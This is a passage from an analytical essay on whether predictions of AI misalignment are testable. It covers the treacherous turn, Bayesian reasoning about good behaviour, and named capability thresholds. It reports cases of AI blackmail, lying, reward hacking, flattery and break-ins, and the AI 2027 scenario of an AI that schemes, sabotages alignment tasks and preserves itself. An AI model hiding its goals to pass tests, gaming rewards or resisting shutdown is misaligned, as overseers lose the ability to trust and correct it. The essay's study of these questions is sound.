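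Someone who leaves the threshold open can explain an AI's good behaviour by saying that it isn't intelligent enough yet. Expecting concealment adds a second explanation, that the AI is above the threshold and looks harmless because it is so intelligent. A person who uses both explanations can account for good behaviour at every level of intelligence.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom named this idea the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The legal scholar John Danaher explains its place in Bostrom's wider argument in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). That argument combines the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses with the premise that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Such an AI might take resources that people need to live.

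An obvious reply is to test the AI first. Its developers could keep it in a closed environment, or "box", simulate real situations there, and release it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom's answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the AI has goals that conflict with people's.
2. If it is intelligent enough, it will realize that people are testing it and will release it only if it behaves well.
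3. Getting released would serve its goals better than revealing them would.
4. So it will behave well until it is too strong for people to stop.
5. An AI with good goals would also behave well, so the test can't tell the two apart.

The first step is only a supposition. Bostrom has other arguments that an AI might have such goals, but the treacherous turn doesn't make those goals more likely. It concerns how much people can learn from a test. The second and third steps could also fail. An AI might be unable to tell a test from ordinary use, or it might want something it could only get immediately, so that waiting would gain it nothing.

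### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

Danaher compares Bostrom's answer to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Many philosophers think that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Rowe argues that its suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good, so it probably doesn't, and that this is evidence against God's existence. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little about good and evil to draw this conclusion, because God might have a reason they can't understand.

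| | Sceptical theism | The treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | God exists. | A superintelligence might destroy humanity. |
| Objection | Some suffering seems pointless, so it probably is. | An AI that seems safe in many tests probably is. |
| Reply | People can't know all of God's reasons. | People can't know all of the AI's plans. |

One difference is that believers think God is as intelligent and powerful as anything could be and created the whole universe, which nobody thinks about an AI. Another is that sceptical theists doubt that something apparently bad is really bad, whereas Bostrom doubts that something apparently good is really good. Danaher thinks the two positions are similar despite these differences. He doesn't mean the comparison as ridicule, and says that legitimate concerns about AI can easily survive his criticism.

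Danaher suspects that Bostrom came close to claiming that tests could never reassure anyone, though Bostrom may not have meant that. Danaher thinks so partly because Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several safety proposals and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly.

Critics of sceptical theism say it leads to moral paralysis. Most people who found a badly injured child tied to a tree in the woods would help at once. A sceptical theist, according to these critics, ought to wonder whether the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good that helping would prevent. Danaher doesn't say whether this criticism succeeds, but he argues that the treacherous turn may create a similar problem, because people would have to be suspicious of everything any AI did. If an AI could hide its abilities as well as its goals, a dangerous one might already exist. Danaher's examples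 in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer, Watson.

He thinks one could respond to this in two opposite ways. One is to treat it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that rejects an idea because of its absurd consequences:

1. People should abandon or revise any idea that commits them to absurd beliefs.
2. The treacherous turn commits them to absurd beliefs.
3. Therefore, they should abandon or revise it.

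Danaher gives two reasons to accept the second premise. Engineers constantly predict how a machine will behave from how it has behaved, and they are usually right. The treacherous turn also resembles David Hume's argument that no number of past sunrises can prove the sun will rise tomorrow, and people sensibly ignore that argument in everyday life.

The opposite response is to accept that if nobody can tell how a superintelligence might reason, people should be even more worried than Bostrom is and should shut down all AI research. Danaher adds that tests in a box are especially weak evidence, because testers see an AI only in an artificial setting, whereas believers can look for signs of God's intentions in the whole of creation. He answers the objection that stopping research would sacrifice enormous benefits by saying that, if the treacherous turn is a serious possibility, people can't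 be sure that an AI that helps them now will be good for them in the long run.

Danaher doesn't choose between these responses. He concludes that people in this debate need to agree on how plausible a scenario must be before anyone should act on it.

Both responses seem to go too far. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction from experience, while the treacherous turn gives a specific reason to distrust one kind of evidence, because the AI may have something to gain by passing the test. That reason doesn't apply to predicting that the sun will rise. People often discount evidence for reasons like this without becoming sceptical about everything. For example, when people see drivers slow down for speed cameras, they don't conclude that those drivers always keep to the speed limit.

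The treacherous turn alone would also not justify shutting down all AI research. If good behaviour carried no information, people who saw an AI behave well should be exactly as worried afterwards as before. Someone who thought there was a one in a million chance that Watson was plotting against humanity should still think so. They would have to base their level of worry on other evidence, such as what Watson's engineers knew about how it worked.

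### How much good behaviour is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far good behaviour should change someone's mind. Call an AI aligned if it has the goals that its developers intended, and misaligned if it has other goals that it would pursue against their wishes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain AI is misaligned. An aligned AI would behave well in 99% of tests, since even a well-meaning AI makes mistakes. A misaligned one is good at hiding its goals and would behave well in 90%. If the AI behaves well in one test, the probability that it is misaligned becomes:

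(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.45 / 0.945 ≈ 48%

So the test was worth something, but not much. Now suppose that a misaligned AI can't yet hide its goals well and would behave well only half the time. The same result then tells people much more:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.25 / 0.745 ≈ 34%

The same rule gives the probability after bad behaviour.

| How often a misaligned AI behaves well | Probability of misalignment after good behaviour | Probability of misalignment after bad behaviour |
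|---|---|---|
| 99%, the same as an aligned AI | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 91% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |

Good behaviour is completely uninformative only in the top row, where both kinds of AI are equally likely to behave well. They are then equally likely to behave badly, so bad behaviour is uninformative too. Someone who says that good behaviour in a test proves nothing therefore can't treat bad behaviour in the same test as a sign of danger. In the middle row, one lapse raises the probability of misalignment from 50% to 91%. Anyone who would count that lapse as evidence also has to count its absence, even though the absence lowers the probability by only two percentage points.

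Small pieces of evidence can add up. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, an aligned AI would pass every test, and a misaligned one would have an independent 10% chance of failing each test. Ten passes in a row would lower the probability of misalignment to about 26%, and fifty would lower it to less than 1%. But the tests may not be independent. Perhaps nine in ten misaligned AIs would pass every test of a certain kind, and the tenth would fail them all. The first pass would then lower the probability to 47%, and more tests of that kind would not lower it further. The developers would learn more from a different kind of test.

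The table also shows why evidence from AIs that can't yet conceal their goals matters most, though its value depends on those AIs already having the goals in question. Suppose only half of the AIs that will eventually be misaligned have the wrong goals when tested, and the rest behave like aligned AIs until they acquire such goals later. An AI that will eventually be misaligned then has a 74.5% chance of passing the early test (the average of 50% and 99%), and a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to 43% instead of 34%. If all of them acquired the wrong goals later, a pass would leave the probability at 50%.

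A weak AI with bad goals might also behave well without hiding anything. S.K., a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, the absence of attempted takeovers is weak evidence about what today's AIs want. Smaller misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task, is more informative because a weak AI could get away with it.

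The most useful evidence would come from AIs that can act on bad goals but can't yet see that people would catch them. How long that stage lasts is a factual question. According to Danaher, Bostrom allowed for only a brief moment before an AI realized that it should conceal its goals. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass gradually through a long middle period in which people can notice and fix problems. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which can't easily take over the world.

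### The case against Yudkowsky and Soares

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes no testable predictions about weaker AIs and offers little evidence. In the chapter on why AIs would end up with the wrong goals, they found an 800-word dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and effectively no empirical research.

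They also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat the friendliness of present AIs. Every day millions of people use AIs in situations that never came up in training, often with new tools and powers, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, since many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same is true of people. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone. Without specific evidence of a plot, it is sensible to conclude that the coworker is being generous.

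In Bayesian terms, a poisoner and a generous coworker might be equally likely to bring cookies, so bringing them isn't evidence of which one a coworker is. People eat the cookies because they already know that hardly any coworkers are poisoners. The comparison works for AIs only if hostile goals are similarly rare among them, which the two sides dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange goals for a specific reason, the comparison with evolution and birth control that Soares had also used in his essay on long tasks. They expect gradient descent, which trains an AI by repeatedly adjusting the numbers in its neural network, to be as unreliable as evolution at producing the intended goals.

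Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts the whole network, which they think makes it more like human learning. They argue that someone who grows up in a culture that considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably agree. S.K. objects that upbringing is less reliable than this and gives extramarital sex as an example. If Barnett and colleagues are right about training, hostile goals should be rare and the comparison with the coworker is a good one. Researchers can study this question in existing AIs.

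Their third complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares fit their theory to events afterwards. Barnett and colleagues say the two did not anticipate today's language models or predict that AIs this capable would be easy to make friendly, yet have always said their theory was compatible with the new evidence. Some defenders answer that Yudkowsky had long expected a superintelligence to be very good at predicting what people would write. He thought the danger lay in what it would prefer. This is a good answer to people who think language models refuted him by understanding instructions, but Barnett and colleagues are asking about friendliness.

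Their own position is not entirely consistent, because they call the theory unfalsifiable but also say that friendly AIs are evidence against it. They allow that Yudkowsky and Soares may have reinterpreted their earlier claims, or that those claims may always have been too vague to contradict anything, and say that the result is the same either way. But if Yudkowsky and Soares clearly predicted that AIs like today's would be hard to make friendly, their prediction was falsifiable and wrong. If they made no prediction about such AIs, friendly ones don't contradict the theory.

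Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book is closer to theology than to science, because it predicts the end of the world from long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that don't exist. Danaher's comparison is narrower, since he grants many of Bostrom's claims and questions only one step.

### The book's evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares do count some behaviour as evidence. A page of their online supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, contrasts an AI that deeply wants to be helpful with one whose stranger drives happen to coincide with helpfulness under normal conditions. Both would be helpful most of the time, so the way to tell them apart is to look at unusual cases. The page lists six:

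- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, lied about its goals and resorted to blackmail. Anthropic said that the version it released behaved roughly like other models in use.
- Nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person to avoid an update, or at least acted as if they were, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. One user reported that it apologized when caught and then did it again.
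- Grok, a model made by the company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares find the last of these especially telling. If someone asks a chatbot whether encouraging a person's delusions is harmful, it will say yes, but it may still encourage them. So an AI can know what friendly behaviour is without behaving that way.

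Their reason for discounting friendly conversation also differs from the treacherous turn. They say developers repeatedly trained the models to sound friendly, so the models would sound friendly whatever was going on inside them, just as a model can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one. This doesn't require today's chatbots to be plotting anything. Barnett and colleagues are therefore rejecting a more extreme view than the one on this page when they describe AIs that decide every day to hide their motives as part of a secret plan.

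The difference matters because training explains good behaviour only in situations similar to those in training. If AIs also behaved well in strange and stressful situations, this explanation would be less convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour in such situations as evidence for their theory, so by the arithmetic above they have to count good behaviour there as evidence against it.

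Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is human behaviour. They point out that Hitler was a real person and was wildly antisemitic. Such behaviour, they add, is rare in AIs, as it is in people. They also dismiss cases in which users got strange results by searching for inputs that would confuse the model, because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face inputs chosen in that way.

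S.K. answers that Grok doesn't fit that description. Nobody was trying to trick it. Its instructions reportedly just told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing Hitler. S.K. also cites some models' obsession with spirals as a drive that nobody can easily explain. Even if AIs have human drives, S.K. doesn't find this comforting, since humans have committed genocide.

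This exchange is hard to judge because neither side had said beforehand what would count as an alien drive. Flattery, for example, is very human, but one would also expect it from an AI rewarded in training for pleasing users. In a fairer test, each side would state in advance which kinds of misbehaviour its theory makes more likely.

The supplement also warns that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, because later AIs may work very differently. That warning is reasonable, but it weakens the evidence from the six cases as much as the evidence from millions of friendly conversations.

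The four break-ins by Claude models in 2026 were more serious, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the break-ins give little support to the idea that capable models patiently hide their goals.

### Who has to prove what

In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a demand similar to that of Barnett and colleagues. He asked people who warn that AI might kill everyone what their testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. Those are fair questions, but he didn't say what would falsify his own claims that an AI doesn't have goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

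In a 2017 blog post, Häggström called people who apply such demands selectively "vulgopopperians", after Karl Popper. Popper emphasized that a single non-white swan can refute "All swans are white" but no number of white swans can prove it. A vulgopopperian looks for a similar asymmetry between any two hypotheses and uses it to put the whole burden of proof on the one he dislikes.

Häggström's example came from a seminar in Gothenburg, where his colleagues Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi had criticized his and Bostrom's books. The disagreement was about two hypotheses:

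- **H1:** Superintelligence is hard, and human technology won't achieve it by 2100 except perhaps by extreme luck.
- **H2:** Superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology could achieve it by 2100 if progress continues.

According to Häggström, his colleagues treated a superintelligent machine like a non-white swan. They held that people should accept H1 until somebody built one, and they dismissed every argument for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility".

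Häggström then imagines an opponent who dislikes H1 just as much. This opponent says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a provable obstacle to it, and that everyone should accept H2 until somebody finds one. Häggström considers the two positions equally arbitrary.

Dubhashi replied in a later online discussion that he didn't worry either about a black hole at the CERN physics laboratory destroying the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that this disaster was very unlikely, and that nobody had done the same for AI.

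Häggström was writing about whether people could build a superintelligence, but his point also applies to what a superintelligence might want. One person might assume that AIs are safe until somebody catches one plotting, and another that they are dangerous until somebody proves that they aren't. Neither assumption helps us estimate how likely an AI is to have hostile goals.

Häggström's argument shows that no hypothesis should be accepted by default, but the evidence may still heavily favour one. A burden of proof can also be reasonable when deciding how to act. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, even if most new drugs are safe, because a mistake could kill people. Someone could ask AI companies to meet a similar standard without believing that their AIs are probably hostile.

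### Whether both sides are equally untestable

Some people who take the danger seriously argue that it makes no sense to call a theory unfalsifiable without comparing it with a rival. If "Advanced AI will kill everyone" and "Advanced AI will be safe" predict the same observations until shortly before the end, nobody can test one against the other until it is too late. The optimistic theory is then as untestable as the pessimistic one.

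Critics answer with a religious example. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute "Jesus will never return", but his not returning tomorrow wouldn't refute "Jesus will return one day". So a claim can be falsifiable, in the usual sense, when its negation is not. Similarly, one rebellious AI would refute "No AI will ever turn against people", but no number of obedient ones would refute "Some AI eventually will".

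But the defenders are right about evidence. Under Bayes' rule, an observation favours whichever theory made it more likely. If both sides were equally confident that AIs would behave well this year, then a year of good behaviour favours neither. A critic may still have good reasons to reject the pessimistic theory, such as thinking it improbable from the start, but the fact that it hasn't been refuted is not a further reason to reject it.

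The same reasoning applies to a pessimist who has become more confident of disaster by watching AI develop. They must have seen something that their theory made more likely than the alternatives did. Different events could then have made them less confident, so their theory was testable. They might answer that they changed their mind by thinking, as a mathematician can prove a theorem without new observations. That is possible, but then they should be able to explain their thinking, and they can't also cite recent events as support.

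Complaints about falsifiability can still help in judging whom to trust. Fortune-tellers avoid saying anything their customers wouldn't already expect, while good forecasters look for questions on which they disagree with others and are willing to bet on them. Someone who fails this test may still hold a true theory, but there is less reason to take their word for it. There is a separate dispute about how much a theory of disaster must predict before the disaster happens.

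### True theories that nobody could test

A claim isn't false just because nobody can test it. The negation of an untestable claim is often untestable too, as with claims that don't specify how intelligent "sufficiently intelligent" is. If all untestable claims were false, a claim and its negation would sometimes both be false.

In about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried every distant galaxy out of sight. Astronomers living then might wrongly conclude that theirs was the only galaxy, because their telescopes would show no others.

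Copernicus's theory is a real example. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the course of a year. Nobody could see this shift, and Copernicus explained that the stars were too far away. Nobody knew how far away they were, so the explanation was reasonable even though it may sound like an excuse. *Falsificationism Unfalsified* argues that it would have been arbitrary to prefer the earlier, smaller estimate of the distance just because it came first. Astronomers finally measured the shift in the 1830s.

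In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher John Norton gives the example of atomic theory. For most of its history, the theory was unfalsifiable because its supporters had to say that atoms were far too small to detect. Norton thinks this was a weakness, but that it would have been clumsy to put atoms in the same category as the invisible spirits of nineteenth-century spiritualists.

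These examples show that an untestable theory can be true, but not that it is likely to be. People remember atoms because they turned out to exist, and have forgotten most of the undetectable things people proposed that didn't. Copernicus and the atomists also had other evidence. Copernicus could explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and the atomists could explain why chemical elements combine in fixed proportions. Someone who believes that well-behaved AIs are hiding hostile goals needs similar support, such as evidence about how training shapes an AI's goals.

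It is sensible to distrust untestable claims, because it is easy to go on believing one for bad reasons. But the claim that a well-behaved AI has a 5% chance of being hostile needs much less support than the claim that it has a 95% chance. Danaher suggests that even a 5% or 10% risk of extinction may be high enough to take seriously. A risk of that size might justify expensive precautions, but it wouldn't justify saying that disaster is nearly certain.

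Copernicus's explanation was also testable, because if the stars were merely too far away, a good enough telescope would show the shift. The treacherous turn can be tested in a similar way, since an AI that behaves well only to pass tests should behave differently when it doesn't realize it is being tested. Anyone who explains good behaviour as concealment should therefore expect good tests of that kind to catch at least some AIs, and should become less confident if such tests keep finding nothing.

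## Capability levels that have been named

Several writers have tried to say how capable an AI would have to be before it resisted shutdown, sought power or deceived its developers. Such a threshold is a named level if people can check whether an AI has reached it without looking at whether the AI does any of those things. If an AI passed the check and still accepted shutdown, nobody could explain this by saying it wasn't intelligent enough.

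### Arbital and the off-switch

Arbital's entry on advanced agents uses "advanced" as a placeholder for whatever abilities make a particular problem arise, partly to avoid arguments about words. If a philosophy student claims to have proved that no machine can be truly intelligent, one can reply that it doesn't matter what we call a machine that is building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture the energy of a whole star. That is a good answer to the student, but building a Dyson sphere doesn't work as a threshold, because an AI that is building one has already done what people wanted to predict.

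The entry is more specific about shutdown. According to its author, the AIs of the time were nowhere near trying to resist it, but this would happen if an AI had, for example, two capabilities:

1. **Big-picture strategic awareness:** the AI knows that it is a computer, that it has an off-switch, and that it is less likely to achieve its goals if someone uses the switch.
2. **Cross-domain consequentialism:** it works backwards from its goals to its actions, and does this across many different subjects.

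A beaver can build a dam, but it can't study how bees build a hive and use honeycomb to make a stronger dam. An AI with the second capability could make this kind of connection. For example, it might realize that it could use its own memory to imitate a phone signal, and so reach the internet and more computing power.

Most of the first condition is easy to check by asking the AI. Current chatbots can explain that they run on computers and that an AI can't finish a task after someone switches it off. But whether a shutdown would get in the way of an AI's goals depends on what those goals are, as well as on what the AI can do. A shutdown wouldn't set back the parcel robot, for example, if it had a reliable replacement.

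The second condition is a matter of degree, and the entry doesn't specify what degree is enough. Claude's break-ins in 2026 took planning, but AIs still do worse on tasks that call for judgment, so people could reasonably disagree about whether current AIs qualify. An AI that always chose whatever action best served its goals would certainly qualify, but for an AI like that the prediction is nearly true by definition.

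The entry also includes a disclaimer that the aim isn't "defining observational thresholds for society first needing to think about a problem". Developers may need to have solved a problem by the time an AI first has the relevant capabilities, so they can't wait until then to start work.

This disclaimer keeps the case for preparing early, but it means the two capabilities can't be used as an alarm. Nobody can tell from the entry when the work should begin, and nothing that today's AIs do could show that it is too soon. Even so, the claim about what happens at that level still needs a test.

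One commenter complained that the author switches between discussing extremely powerful AIs and AIs that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The difference matters because people could test a prediction about the less powerful AIs much sooner.

### Levels at which something is possible or predicted

The entry says that resistance to shutdown "would happen" given the two capabilities, but that an ability to model other minds only "potentially leads to" an AI hiding facts about itself.

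An enabling level is one at which X becomes possible. Every agent that does X has reached it:

X(a) → I(a) ≥ t

A predictive level is one at which somebody expects X to happen. In the strict form of the prediction, every agent that has reached the level does X:

I(a) ≥ t → X(a)

For example, a child may have to be 120 centimetres tall to reach the biscuit tin, which makes that height an enabling level. Parents can't tell from height alone whether a child who can reach the tin will take a biscuit.

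A shorter child who reached the tin would show that the enabling level was wrong, while a taller child who left the biscuits alone would contradict only the prediction. An enabling level can therefore be a factual claim, and it helps people decide when to take precautions. But it doesn't answer the complaint that a prediction about sufficiently intelligent agents is unfalsifiable, because an agent above the enabling level can behave well without contradicting it.

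### Carlsmith's three properties

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith named three properties of the AIs that worried him in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021):

- **Advanced capability:** the AI is better than the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, using a model of the world.
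- **Strategic awareness:** its model is reasonably accurate about what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

Testers can check the first property by comparing an AI with leading experts, and the third by asking the AI questions. An AI needs to excel at only some of the tasks to have the first property, so the best current AIs arguably have it already.

The second is harder to check, and Carlsmith warned that unclear concepts in this area were one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead people. One approach is to look for plans inside the system. Another comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that something has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Testers who take Dennett's approach should use behaviour unrelated to power, such as how the AI organizes a long programming project.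 Classifying an AI as an agent because it had tried to gain power would make the definition of the level circular.

The three properties don't imply that an AI will seek power. Carlsmith reaches that conclusion with further premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. Developers will have strong incentives to build AIs with these properties.
2. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem attractive to use.
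3. Some of them will seek power in ways that do serious damage, for example more than $1 trillion worth.
4. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, which would be an existential catastrophe.

So the properties are an enabling level, and the prediction depends mainly on the second premise. Evidence could count heavily against that premise, which would be false if developers routinely and cheaply built AIs with all three properties that never sought power in unintended ways. One harmless AI wouldn't be enough, because Carlsmith expects only some of these AIs to do damage. The $1 trillion figure also makes the prediction more specific, since people are often vague about how much power-seeking they are predicting.

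In a later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considered AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power afterwards, which he called scheming. He put the probability of this at about 25% if developers use ordinary machine-learning methods to train goal-directed AIs "sophisticated enough to scheme". The quoted phrase describes the level of capability that makes scheming possible, and the 25% is a separate prediction about whether AIs at that level would scheme. Critics may think the estimate is too high, but it isn't circular, because Carlsmith did not make scheming part of the definition of intelligence.

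### Hard tasks

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett, who is not the Barnett of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, named a level that is meant to be predictive in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024). They consider AIs that can do original science on a large scale, such as curing cancer. Their other examples include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program and proving Fermat's Last Theorem. What they call hard tasks have four features:

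- Very few of the possible sequences of actions lead to success.
- People can describe the result they want but not the steps. Asking someone to bake a cake and leaving them to work out how is more like this than giving them a recipe.
- The AI has to do things that it didn't learn in its original training.
- The work calls for many different skills.

None of these features mentions power or shutdown, so people can judge whether an AI has completed a hard task without knowing what it wants. The AI doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Gillen and Barnett then argue roughly as follows:

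1. A hard task involves obstacles that nobody can predict, so the AI can't have memorized how to deal with them all.
2. It must therefore work out new strategies as it goes along, and it needs some way of recognizing which ones will lead to success.
3. An AI that can do this will behave as if it were robustly pursuing outcomes.
4. Current training methods reward outward behaviour, which many different goals could produce, so the AI will probably end up pursuing outcomes that nobody intended.
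5. People will find it hard to contain an AI like that while still getting useful work from it, and the result will be catastrophic.

They also define what it is to care only about outcomes. Let A stand for what the AI does early on, S for the later state of the world, and G for its goal being met:

P(G | S, A) = P(G | S)

Whether the AI met its goal depends only on how things turned out. If the goal is for a patient to be free of cancer and otherwise healthy, it makes no difference which treatment worked. A rule such as "always act kindly" instead applies to the actions themselves. An AI could follow such rules while pursuing an outcome, including a rule to stop when someone tells it to.

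The first three steps resemble Soares's argument that AIs which can do long tasks will want things, and are plausible for the same reasons. The fourth is a claim about training, which researchers can investigate in AIs well below the level. If training reliably produced the intended goals, even in unfamiliar situations, the argument would fail however capable the AIs were.

Gillen and Barnett call catastrophe the "default" outcome, not a certain one. They think current methods are unlikely to produce a safe AI of this kind, but they don't think one is impossible. They also say they may have made mistakes that would dramatically change their conclusions. Their title makes an exception for fundamental advances, so if an AI cured cancer and harmed nobody, a defender could say that someone must have made such an advance. To prevent this, the defender would have to say beforehand what would count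 as one.

In 2024 they didn't think that AIs had reached this level. AIs have since solved major open problems in mathematics, and the list of examples includes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A defender could reply that a proof takes a narrower range of skills than landing on the Moon. The definition included a range of skills from the start, so this reply isn't an excuse invented afterwards. But a defender who gives it should also take Fermat's Last Theorem off the list.

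### Probabilities of scheming

In *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tried to say in advance how evidence would affect his views. He discussed the probability of scheming under various scenarios, setting aside any measures to prevent it, and described an optimistic and a pessimistic case.

Someone who makes estimates in advance can also calculate how reassuring an absence of evidence should be. Suppose a person thinks there is a 25% chance that scheming is a big problem. If it is, they expect a 55% chance that unmistakable evidence, such as catching an AI in the act, will appear before AIs become very powerful. If it isn't, they expect no such evidence. If AIs became very powerful and none had appeared, the probability that scheming was a big problem would be:

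(0.25 × 0.45) / (0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.1125 / 0.8625 ≈ 13%

So the probability that scheming was a big problem would fall by almost half, to about one in eight. On this view, good behaviour is evidence of safety but not proof of it. Greenblatt's essay is subtitled "A quantitative description of how I expect to change my mind", and few people on either side of the debate have tried to provide one.

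Greenblatt also discusses factors besides capability that could affect the probability of scheming, such as how aware an AI seems to be of its situation during training and how often it gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring (reward hacking). Two equally capable AIs could therefore differ in how likely they are to scheme.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives a probability for a more definite level, the first AIs that can make alignment research ten times faster. Its author estimates a 15% chance that these AIs will scheme, down from the 25% the author might have guessed in 2022. The estimate is lower partly because the reward hacking researchers have seen so far mostly isn't of a kind that would encourage scheming, so the behavior of real AIs did affect it. But these considerations made little difference to the author's view of vastly superhuman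 AIs, so the claim about the highest levels is harder to test.

A company could check whether AIs had reached this level by timing similar research projects with and without them. AIs seem to have been well short of it in mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast by the research group AI Futures Project, mentions an estimate by Greenblatt that AI was making AI research and development about 1.7 times as productive.

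### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs whose motives change as their abilities grow.

| AI | Ability | Motives |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, January 2027 | Almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering | Mostly what OpenBrain intended, with some flattery |
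| Agent-3, March 2027 | Better than the best human coders, and much faster and cheaper | Wants its work to look good to OpenBrain, but isn't plotting |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | Each copy is better at AI research than any human | Knows that it wants something different from OpenBrain, and schemes to get it |

In the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive on its own if it escaped and wanted to. The finding describes an enabling level rather than a predictive one, because it doesn't show that Agent-2 would want to do so.

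AI 2027 also makes a specific guess about shutdown. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because this happens all the time in ordinary research. But the copies as a group try to preserve themselves and gain influence, much as human organizations do. If this guess is right, an experimenter who switched off a single copy could see no resistance and wrongly conclude that the group wouldn't resist either.

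"AI 2027" also describes some evidence that could expose the scheming. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Sensors that monitor Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception, although they sometimes give false alarms.

The story doesn't imply that every AI as capable as Agent-4 would scheme. Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and changes during a lot more training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. In an alternative ending, the company slows down and adopts a safer approach, and its superintelligent AIs turn out to have the intended goals. AI 2027 also says that the story would be more optimistic if AIs at this stage still reasoned mostly in plain English that honestly reflected their thinking.

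They weren't confident about the motives either. In an episode of the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals in the story, in which AIs come to value things like knowledge and influence for their own sake. The authors had chosen specific goals to make the story concrete, and any specific guess was unlikely to be right.

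*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) gives estimates by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of what goals an AI at Agent-3's level would have. They agreed that this AI would understand human intentions at least as well as people do, know a lot about its own situation and work for weeks without help, but they disagreed about its goals. Kokotajlo put the chance that getting rewarded would be prominent among them at 50%, Lifland at 20% and Larsen at 5%. For the goals in the developers' written instructions, their estimates were 25%, 40% and 5%, respectively. Each person's estimates could add up to more than 100% because an AI could have several prominent goals.

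These differences suggest that even a precise description of an AI's abilities leaves a lot open about its goals. They also mean that if someone found a reliable way to identify the goals of real AIs, the evidence could favour one author's view over another's.

The *AI 2027* team's forecasts for an AI that could outperform the best human coders have since moved later, during 2025, and then earlier again, in 2026, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). The team now also forecasts a similar but slightly lower level, the Automated Coder, which an AI reaches when a company developing advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this level moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

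In mid-2026, the group estimated that real progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the story, and no AI was yet an Automated Coder. The group had also found a problem with using time horizons to forecast when one would arrive, because it didn't know what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether any finite one would be enough. It now gives more weight to "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies.

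Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was currently 2, that an Automated Coder would need about 20, and that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. It would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

On this simple calculation, the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. But people disagree about even the current uplift. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while surveyed Anthropic employees gave an average estimate of 4. Someone who defines a capability level by uplift should therefore say how to measure it.

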